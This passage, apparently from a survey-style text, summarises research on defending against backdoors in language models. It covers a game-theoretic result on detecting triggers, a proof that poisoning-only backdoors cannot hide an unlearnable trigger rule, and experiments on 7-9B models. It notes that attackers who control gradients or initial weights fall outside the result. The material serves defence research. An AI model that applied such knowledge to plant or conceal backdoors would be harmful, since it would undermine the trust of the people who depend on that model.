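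A defender can also look for the trigger while the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game in which the attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and the defender must decide whether a given input activates it. The defender can do this efficiently whenever an efficient algorithm could learn the model's class of functions from examples. For the much larger class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions.

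Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The training procedure must learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it.

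Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it requires the defender to already have examples of triggered inputs. The same reasoning should apply to a basic blind backdoor, because the malicious code also trains the model on the trigger through labelled copies. It does not apply to an attacker who writes gradients freely or sets the starting weights, since those gradients or weights could carry information about the trigger that no labelled example contains.
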